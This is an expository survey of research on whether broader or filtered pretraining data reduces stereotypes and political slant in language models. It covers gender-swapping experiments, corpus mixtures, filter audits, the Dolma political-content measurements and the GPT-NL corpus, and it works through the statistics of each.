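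The new text should go into pretraining. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that further training on old prose let a model imitate its style well enough to fool an automated judge but not human readers. It tentatively concluded that a model may need to be pretrained on such prose to simulate historical perspectives reliably. The collections would also need to make up enough of the corpus for the models to learn from them, and each version would need several training runs because bias scores vary by chance.

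The researchers should report coverage, validity, stereotype scores and political slant separately, before and after identical post-training. Training on long essays might well improve a model's coverage of the reasons people give without changing its political slant. That would justify seeking out long-form text as a source of arguments, but not as a cure for bias.

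## What experiments show about training data and bias

To test whether broader text makes a model less biased, researchers can train several models that differ only in their corpus and give them all the same test. Each corpus needs its own pretraining run, so most such experiments use small models. Other researchers have measured the political content of existing corpora and compared it with the answers of models trained on them. Some of the largest experiments on dataset size used captioned images instead of plain text.

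### Where stereotyped associations come from

Yahia and colleagues tracked stereotype scores during the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, when its predictions were still random. The score reached 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of pretraining. The steepest rise came within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text.

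The researchers then checked whether these associations matched the corpus. For each test item, they counted how often the word for a group appeared within 40 words of each trait, and compared the count with chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))].

Here u is the group and v is the trait. Suppose "Italy" appears near "lazy" 80 times when chance would predict 40, and near "diligent" 20 times when chance would predict 20. The PMI is 1 for "lazy" and 0 for "diligent", so the corpus leans towards the stereotype. The more the corpus leaned this way on an item, the more likely the model was to prefer the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers allowed for sentence length and word frequency. This relationship was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000.

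This correlation supports the premise that models take their biases from their data, but it doesn't establish that the data causes the bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested for a causal effect by changing the training text. The researchers trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Words for men made up 2.07% of this corpus and words for women 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger.

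The model trained on the enlarged corpus had a clearly lower average stereotype score across CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet than the model trained on the original corpus. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences lowered the score only slightly. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the gender-swapping experiment with several random seeds (numbers that set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text) and got similar results.

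In another experiment, the researchers deleted every toxic or hateful sentence, about 3.4% of the corpus. This lowered the stereotype score more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences did. When they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead, the score fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than the word counts, because the random duplicates and deletions rule out corpus size as the explanation. But neither change made the corpus broader, since deletion removed text and gender-swapping added copies of existing sentences with the genders reversed. The swapping does support a limited version of the premise that opposed texts offset each other. It worked because someone knew which association to oppose and supplied a counterexample for every instance. An ordinary new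 source doesn't provide such matched counterexamples. If 97% of the nurses in a corpus are women and a new forum describes nurses in the same proportion, adding the forum won't weaken the association.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to have higher stereotype scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models of this type and 0.75 across sixteen standard ones. A better corpus might therefore raise a model's stereotype score just by improving its language skills, and a model with poor language skills might look unbiased.

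### Twenty-five corpora

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models with the same design but different pretraining data. Each had about a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. Some were trained on Dolma 1.7, which combines web pages with other sources such as Reddit and code. Others were trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, or on a mixture of the two.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline (rest is Dolma 1.7) | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
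|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
| 25% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
| 100% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

If the errors in the two corpora cancelled out, a model trained on a mixture should score closer to 50% than a model trained on either corpus alone. No mixture did so on either test. The StereoSet scores showed no steady trend, and the highest came from a mixture. The CrowS-Pairs scores rose with the share of DCLM-Baseline, so every mixture scored between the two corpora, as we would expect if a model roughly averages the associations in its text. These results count against the premise that errors cancel, at least for stereotypes. They aren't strong evidence, though, because both corpora rely heavily on Common Crawl and may contain many of the same stereotypes.

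Removing Reddit from Dolma moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The overall score rose from 56.17% to 56.29% on CrowS-Pairs and fell from 60.97% to 60.40% on StereoSet. These results give little support to the claim that Reddit makes models biased, but neither test measures political slant, which was Kamyshev's complaint.

One result gives tentative support for broader data. Every model trained on Dolma with a source removed had a higher stereotype score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs, and for religion on StereoSet, than the model trained on all of Dolma. But these comparisons share a single baseline. If the full Dolma model happened to score unusually low in those two categories, removing any source would appear to make stereotyping worse. The categories are also small, with 72 and 79 test items.

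The researchers tested only one model per corpus, so they couldn't directly measure how much the scores would have varied by chance. Their ten models that differed only in the random seed give a rough idea of that variation.

| | Ten seeds, one corpus | 25 corpora, one seed each |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, lowest to highest | 3.94 points | 7.75 points |
| CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | 1.21 | 1.77 |
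| StereoSet, lowest to highest | 2.94 points | 4.32 points |
| StereoSet, standard deviation | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores tends to grow with the number of models, so the standard deviations make a fairer comparison. If chance affected both groups equally, it would account for 47% of the variance between corpora on CrowS-Pairs (1.21²/1.77²) and 54% on StereoSet (0.84²/1.14²). About half of the apparent effect of the corpus could therefore be noise. This estimate is uncertain because the ten models had only 410 million parameters and trained on a different corpus for three times as many tokens, so chance might matter more or less in the larger models.

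The mixture with the highest StereoSet score was 1.57 points above DCLM-Baseline alone, well within the range across the ten seeds. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier ranked highest for educational value made a much larger difference. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%, a bigger change than the whole range across seeds, so the narrower corpus gave the score closer to 50%. But filtering doesn't reliably help either, since a different quality filter raised the score of another web corpus by 3.70 points.

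### More languages and more dialects

A corpus in several languages is clearly broader than a corpus in one. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 sentence pairs about stereotypes in Indonesia, such as whether Sundanese people are friendly or stiff. They translated the pairs into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, then trained a small model from scratch on each of six corpora.

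Among the corpora with only Indonesian text, one from Common Crawl produced a stereotype score of 58.5%, Wikipedia 55.5% and a news site 54.6%. Common Crawl includes far more sources than a single news site, so the broader corpus had the higher score in this comparison. Hanif and colleagues think the difference arose because people had reviewed the Wikipedia and news articles before publication.

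They then replaced 20% of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia. The stereotype score rose in every language they tested. The Common Crawl experiments showed a similar pattern, except that on the Indonesian pairs, the corpus with the most Javanese and Sundanese text had a lower score than those with less.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the new text was more prejudiced. A model that hasn't learned Javanese chooses between two Javanese sentences more or less at random, so it scores about 50%. Once it learns the language, it can also learn the stereotypes that people express in it. Results from larger models fit this explanation. Sailor2-8B, an existing model trained further on regional languages, scored 6.1 points higher on average than the original. The results therefore support the premise that broad corpora add material that narrow ones leave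 out, but that material includes prejudices.

The evidence is only suggestive. Hanif and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, and a score from 544 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, which is as large as the gap between web text and news. Using the same pairs for every model does make the comparison somewhat more precise, and a rise that appears in several languages is harder to attribute to chance.

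Breadth within a language can also matter. *BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, 2025) compared Basque language models trained on standard text, on more varied text, or on both. The standard corpus had 1.22 billion words, mostly from news, Wikipedia and web pages. The varied corpus had 188 million words from social media and 21 million from older books, many of them in dialect. The table gives the models' average accuracy on 15 language tasks.

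| Model size (parameters) | Standard text | Varied text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 72.58 | 70.96 | 72.37 |
| 124 million | 73.70 | 72.04 | 73.76 |
| 355 million | 75.35 | 73.43 | 76.24 |

Only the largest model gained noticeably from combining the two. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that small models may not learn rare material even when it is in their corpus. But on reasoning questions in three Basque dialects, even the largest model did slightly worse than the model trained only on standard text, although its training data contained far more dialect.

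None of the 15 tasks measured stereotypes or opinions. In one, models had to identify the stance of Twitter posts about vaccines, which a model can do well without presenting either side fairly. The Basque results support the premise that broad corpora give a model more to draw on, provided the model is large enough to use it, but they don't show whether the model becomes less biased.

### A hundred billion captioned images

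Researchers have run the largest tests of scale on models that learn to match images to text. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs of images and captions from the web, ten times as many as in the largest collection previously reported. They also drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs. They matched the amount of training, so a model trained on the 10 billion pairs went through them ten times, while a model trained on all 100 billion went through them once.

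Because the samples were random, each kind of content made up about the same share of every collection. Something that appears in one in every hundred million pairs would appear about ten times in the smallest collection and a thousand times in the largest. The experiment therefore tests whether more examples of rare things help when their share stays the same.

Training on more image-text pairs helped models with rare content. In one test, models had to identify the country of a photograph from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from around the world. Accuracy rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. Performance also improved in languages with little text online, such as Telugu, while scores on standard tests with mostly Western content hardly changed. Error rates became more equal between groups, but the larger collection had no effect on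 two measures of gender bias, one of which tested associations between gender and occupation.

This is expected, because a larger random sample includes more kinds of nurses from more countries, but the proportion who are women stays about the same. The result supports the premise that large collections include what smaller ones leave out, and weakens the inference that stereotypes will therefore fade. When Wang and colleagues changed the proportions, raising seven rare languages to 1% of the training data each, performance in those languages improved significantly with little loss in common ones.

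Earlier work found that larger datasets could make bias worse. Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images. The rate of hateful content in the captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that models trained on the two collections stereotyped people by race, especially Black men, and that this got worse with the larger collection.

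The overall evidence is more mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises research in which moving to the larger collection doubled the gender skew of some models. The move also made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men as criminal and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to use the label.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' random samples differ mainly in size, while the two LAION collections also differ in content. More of the same data left gender associations unchanged, and a larger collection with a higher rate of hateful captions often made stereotyping worse. Both findings support the premise that bias comes from the data, although a model that matches captions to pictures may not respond to its data exactly as a language model does.

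### Left and right in open corpora

Stereotype tests can't show whether a model's political slant comes from its training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the published training data of three model families. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics collections. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

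| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

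All four pretraining corpora leaned left, although different teams had built them from largely different documents. This supports Meta's complaint about the text available on the internet. It also makes it unlikely that political leanings cancel out in a broad corpus, because the sources share a tilt. But the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents doesn't measure how far a corpus is from neutral. Ceron and colleagues reject equal numbers of each as a goal, and the two groups also differ in topic. The left-leaning documents focused more on minority rights and renewable energy, and the right-leaning ones more on taxation, gun laws and Christianity.

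The classifier could have distorted these ratios in either direction. On news articles that people had already labelled, it found only 59% of the left-leaning ones but 75% of the right-leaning ones. When it did call an article left-leaning it was right 83% of the time, and for right-leaning articles 80%. To estimate the true number of documents on each side, we can multiply the number of labels by the share that were correct and divide by the share of such articles that the classifier found. The ratio for Dolma 3 then rises to

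1.77 × (0.83 / 0.59) / (0.80 / 0.75) ≈ 2.3.

But news articles are a poor guide to a corpus in which 94% of documents are neutral. The Dolma 3 sample had about 445,000 documents labeled neutral. Suppose the classifier mislabeled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning. About 4,500 of its 18,196 left-leaning labels would be wrong, and the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 1.3. At twice that error rate, the lean to the left would disappear.

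The published margin for Dolma 3, from 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for chance in the choice of documents, not for such errors. Ceron and colleagues made a separate estimate without a classifier, by counting articles from news outlets with known political leanings. This estimate showed a lean in the same direction in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, so the direction of the lean is more certain than its size.

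### Eight issues and a correlation of 0.88

Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets with the models on eight issues, including migration, social welfare, and law and order. They measured a dataset's stance on an issue as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. For the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voter quizzes. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions, 30 times each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

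Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, but only 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia often failed to give a valid answer, which may explain the weaker correlation.

A correlation over eight points is imprecise even when it is high. For Falcon and RefinedWeb it was 0.88, but the interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98. The seven pairs of models and datasets also provide much less than seven independent confirmations, because the datasets resemble one another. The stances of the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96. If a model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and another corpus has one of 0.96 with Dolma 3, then the model's correlation with that other corpus must be at least

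0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.77,

even if the model never read it. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus.

Something else could also have produced both patterns. Most writing about environmental protection may favour it, and an assistant that has learned to sound considerate may favour it too, regardless of the balance of its corpus. A correlation also doesn't show that a model is only as one-sided as its text. If a corpus had stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model had stances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation would be perfect even though the model was far more one-sided.

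Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified the documents' stances, and its errors add more uncertainty. On average, 77% of its labels matched human judgements. Random errors would usually weaken the correlation, so the true figure could be higher than 0.88. But if language models share a bias, such as reading ambiguous text as support for open borders, the classifier would skew the corpus labels in the same direction as the models' answers, and the correlation would be too high.

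Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause. A direct test would be to change the balance of documents on one issue, retrain the model and check whether its stance moved on that issue alone. Until someone does this, the study is moderate evidence that political slant comes from the data, and weaker than the gender-swapping experiment's evidence that stereotypes do.

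### How post-training changes the range of views

An early study suggested that post-training could undo the benefit of a broad corpus. It compared models' answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) reports that models with additional training on human feedback were less representative of the public than models without it. Models at the time reflected some groups especially poorly, including widowed people, people aged 65 and over, and those who regularly attended religious services.

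Yahia and colleagues found that overall stereotype scores changed little after pretraining, and their tests inside three small models suggest that post-training left the underlying associations largely in place. In each test sentence, they scrambled the model's representation of the group, which removed the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the model's internal state at one point at a time and measured how much of the original preference returned. In each post-trained model, states copied from its base version restored the preference about as well as the model's own states.

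The strength of the preference changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These figures come from the probabilities the models gave to prewritten sentences. An assistant could learn not to write a stereotype it rates as likely, so users might see more improvement than these figures show.

Political stances also kept their direction but often became stronger. Olmo 3 leaned the same way on each issue before and after post-training. Its example answers contained less political text than its pretraining corpora, but the stances in them were significantly stronger on five of the eight issues. The same was true of the preference pairs on three issues. Some of the model's apparent strengthening could come from the test, because base models often fail to answer questions as asked, which pulls their measured stances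 towards zero.

These results are compatible with the warning from 2023, because a model can keep the direction of its views while losing much of their range. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to the congestion charge 62% of the time and the finished assistant does so 95% of the time. Most answers favour the charge in both cases, but the effective number of viewpoints falls from about 1.9 to 1.1. It is therefore doubtful that the wider range of views gained from broader data survives post-training, although stereotypes seem to survive it quite well. None of these studies applied the same post-training to base models trained on a narrow and a broad corpus.

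The coverage reward that Fu and colleagues used to widen a small model's answers also worked on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Average coverage score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not asked for several perspectives | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, explicitly asked for them | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4, explicitly asked for them | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after coverage training, not asked | 47.2 |

The training also needed a second reward, for perspectives that differed from one another. Without it, a smaller model raised its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. The trained Qwen3-8B's advantage over GPT-5.4 didn't carry over to a separate benchmark of social and political questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. But the trained model still did better than the original, which scored 0.337 when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

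Asking for several perspectives raised Qwen3-8B's score without any additional training, so some of those perspectives must already have been available to the model. But before the reward training, Fu and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 answers that a larger model had written using the reference viewpoints. Some of the new perspectives could have come from those answers instead of the original corpus.

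A language model generated the reference viewpoints, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues warn that these viewpoints may favour the values of majority groups.

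## Broad data against selected data

Developers remove most of the web text they collect before training a model. Few of their filtering rules mention a group of people or a political position, but a rule can still change whose writing remains. The choice between broad and selected data therefore depends partly on what each filter removes besides the text it is meant to remove.

### How the filters work

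The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any text that contains a listed term. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, used a list of mostly sexual terms known as the Shutterstock list. Anyone can inspect such a list, but it can't distinguish pornography from a sex-education leaflet. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) also applied Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, to a sample of Common Crawl. Its five most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white", so it would flag many harmless sentences from biographies and history books.

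A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It gives each text a score, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. Classifiers can partly account for context, but they often give different results for the same text. The one that the Allen Institute used to clean its Dolma corpus flagged 2,649 sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample. Another, which the makers of the Pile had used, flagged only 35.8% of those.

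Quality classifiers compare each document with examples of good writing. For GPT-3, those examples came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Another method uses a small model trained on Wikipedia and drops documents whose wording the model predicts poorly. Ziems and colleagues point out that this mostly keeps standard American English, written in the third person and in a neutral, fairly formal tone. An angry first-person post by a motorist would do badly even if its argument were good.

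Text that quality classifiers rate highly can still be harmful. A classifier based on Wikipedia removed 15% of the text in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample but kept over 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that highly rated text may also be false. The classifiers can also discard useful material that doesn't look like their training examples. Ma and colleagues found that a popular classifier, trained to favour instructions and answers to questions, removed so much programming code that models trained on the remaining text predicted code less well.

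Language filters estimate how likely each document is to be in the target language and remove those with low scores. They tend to give lower scores to dialects, so a filter for Dutch can remove documents written in Dutch dialects.

### How a filter changes a group's share

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are by speakers of a dialect. A filter keeps 20% of their texts and 50% of everyone else's, which leaves 20 texts in the dialect and 450 others. The dialect's share has fallen from 10% to 20/470, or about 4.3%. In general, if a group starts with a share s, and the filter keeps a fraction a of its texts and b of the rest, its new share is

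s′ = sa / [sa + (1 − s)b].

Only the ratio of a to b affects the result. A filter that kept 2% of everyone's texts would discard far more writing but leave the dialect at 10%. Filters also compound, so a second filter with the same effect as the first would leave 4 dialect texts and 225 others, a share of 1.7%.

C4's word list disproportionately removed documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted these documents in versions of C4 with and without the list. The list cut the corpus from about 395 million documents to 365 million, or by roughly 8%, but it removed 37% of the documents in African American Language. Their share of the corpus fell by about a third from 0.11%.

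These counts rely on a classifier that makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rap artists. Even the texts that looked genuine included song lyrics and posts from corporate social media accounts, which don't reliably show how people normally speak. Removing some of these texts might therefore lose little of value, but a word list can't separate them from the texts worth keeping.

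Early evidence about quality classifiers came from American high-school newspapers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) scored their articles with a copy of GPT-3's quality filter, which tended to give higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. But the paper's statistical model, which included these characteristics, explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

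Different filters can shift a corpus in different directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and how many of those mentions each filter removed. Combining their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin gives women's share of the remaining mentions.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
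|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, pages recommended on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text make women more underrepresented. The word list and the toxicity classifier did lower women's share, but only slightly, because they removed so little text. The quality classifiers raised it by a larger amount. These results don't measure how the remaining sentences portray women, and a filter could raise women's share while keeping the most stereotyped descriptions.

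### An audit of four filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of groups, testing the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists and the Dolma and HateBERT classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central America. Hatebase flagged transgender terms slightly less often than cisgender ones, because its list of slurs doesn't cover them.

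The percentages are so high because the comparison covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This restriction can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the web has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. A word list flags 20 sentences about the first group, and the other filters flag 20 more. For the second group, the list flags 15 and the other filters flag 5 more. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 50% for the first group and 75% for the second, even though it flagged more sentences about the first.

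The finding about women has independent support, because Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier removal rates covered all mentions. The findings about transgender people and Central Americans lack that support. The figure for Central America could reflect a cluster of similar pornographic pages, since the list consists mainly of sexual terms. The audit recorded whom a sentence mentioned, so it can't show whose writing the filters removed.

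Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a medical description of how doctors examine warts. But Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure probably doesn't apply to flagged text in general. The students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time, and two people can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

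The filters also let harmful material through. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, a separate safety model classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. Stranisci and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that these filters are crude, but weaker evidence about how much they reduce any group's share of a corpus.

### The case for leaving everything in

If filters make so many mistakes, developers could stop using them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this option on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions of the sample, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of its tokens. Keeping only English text left 28.2%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and compared the best result from each version.

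With little computing power, filtering helped. A model with 15 million parameters never did better when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on four of the five filtered versions. Once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text beat all five, even though the test text was fairly clean, such as the English part of C4 and a collection of educational web pages.

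In some experiments, the researchers also deliberately added junk by shuffling the words in extra web documents. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters predicted normal text better when it was trained on the shuffled documents as well as the originals. The exception was when shuffled documents outnumbered originals eight to one, and the researchers expected that model to catch up too. Models can still learn from shuffled text because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still has "France" near "Paris".

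Mohri and colleagues explain the importance of size with a simplified model that has room for r patterns. Training fills this room with the strongest patterns, and the avoidable error is

Σ σⱼ², summed over every pattern j after the first r,

where σⱼ² measures the strength of each pattern, from strongest to weakest. Suppose two useful patterns have strengths of 9 and 1, and a pattern in the junk has a strength of 4. A model with room for two patterns learns the strongest useful one and the junk, and misses the other useful one. A model with room for three learns everything, so the junk no longer displaces anything.

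This is a good reason not to assume that low-quality text must make a model worse. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) similarly found that keeping a broad range of examples worked better than strict filtering for training models to answer questions about images. But for text, the advantage may not appear for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the size of the largest training run they cite, and the estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

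More importantly, the main measure was how well models predicted text, not how biased they were. Better prediction can accompany higher stereotype scores, as it did in Trhlik and colleagues' small models. The simplified model also assumes that a system can always tell useful text from junk. That's easy with random strings, but a prejudiced sentence about nurses may begin with the same words as a fair one.

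Mohri and colleagues accept that coherent false statements could do harm. They would expect a model to learn that Copenhagen was the capital of France if enough documents said so. To see how common such errors are, they used another language model to compare web documents with test questions in four academic subjects. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about astronomy and genetics, but it is weak evidence about rumours or stereotypes, where the false version may be more popular than the truth.

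### Toxic text and later correction

A filter can also make later training harder by removing examples of what the model should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

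| Correction | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more. Steering worked less well when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text.

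Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct representation. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the 4chan model's internal state than from the comparison model's.

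The result challenges the idea that removing bad text always produces better behaviour, but it comes from small models, with two training runs for each mixture, and covers only a narrow kind of bias. The scores came from an automated toxicity classifier and don't measure political slant. The benefit also depends on someone applying the correction, because the uncorrected model is the more toxic one.

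### The cost of English only

When a model will mostly serve English speakers, its developers may remove other languages from the training data. Research on image models suggests that this also removes knowledge of places. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using either English captions only or captions from around the world translated into English. Translating the captions separates the effect of the pictures' origins from the effect of learning more languages.

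| Test | English captions only | Worldwide captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, mostly Western images | 70.4% | 68.2% |

One model trained only on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. The English-only models also recognised 62.4% of items from households in the highest income group but only 29.9% from those in the lowest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points, which is still large.

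A developer who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the English filter had improved the model. Even without an explicit language rule, the selected data may still favour English. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) notes that developers often use an existing model to decide which captions match their images, and that this can favour English if the existing model does.

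Pouget and colleagues distinguish recognising things from different cultures from avoiding stereotypes about the people in them. Their results support the claim that broader data improves recognition, but don't show whether it reduces prejudice. A text model might also lose less when its data is filtered to English, because people write about Tehran in English, though those writers may not live there.

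### The case for selection

Some text does harm that no amount of other text can offset. If a model memorises someone's home address, adding a million pages on other subjects doesn't make the address private again. Abusive text can teach a model insults even when the corpus also contains replies to them. Adding more text also doesn't remove a falsehood that most sources repeat.

The makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model with government funding, built a corpus around these concerns. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), they set three conditions for including a dataset: it had to be useful, its licence had to permit commercial use, and it couldn't contain a large amount of harmful or biased text. They also checked samples from each dataset by hand and adjusted the filters for it, for example to keep Dutch dialects from being discarded.

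The team wanted a model that could interpret documents a user supplied, not one that remembered a vast number of facts, so they didn't try to cover everything on the web. This weakens the usual case for broad data. A model given the drivers' submissions to a consultation doesn't need to have memorised their arguments, although it still needs training on enough varied language to understand them.

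Asking writers for permission is also a matter of fairness to them, whatever its effect on the model. Van Oort and colleagues left out data when the legal position was unclear. They also removed personal information, and found none left when they checked 100 documents. A sample of that size can't rule out a small failure rate. If 1% of all documents still contained personal information, a sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance of including none of them.

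But requiring permission also limits which viewpoints are included. The corpus has 36 billion Dutch tokens, and 39% of them come from the documents of municipal councils and other local bodies. It excludes Wikipedia because of Wikipedia's licence. Strict checks reduced the web text with Creative Commons licences from 2.8 billion Dutch tokens to 37 million words. Council papers record arguments between parties, but residents who never address a council will mostly appear in other people's words.

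van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus has little recent information about the world. They partly made up for this in training GPT-NL by adding about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, which they can't release. They also kept historical archives with a lot of harmful content, because these documents help explain Dutch culture. So even a team committed to careful selection sometimes preferred coverage to cleanliness. The paper doesn't report whether a model trained on the corpus is less biased than one trained on ordinary web text.

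### Between keeping and removing

Reweighting lets a developer keep a source but change how often the model trains on it. The GPT-NL team repeats datasets with a low risk of harmful influence more often than those with a high risk. Reweighting can also correct a filter's effect on a group. In the earlier example, repeating the 20 remaining dialect texts two and a half times on average would restore the dialect to 10% of the corpus. But the other 80 texts would still be missing, the repetition would make the model more likely to memorise the remaining 20, and someone would still have to choose the 10% target.

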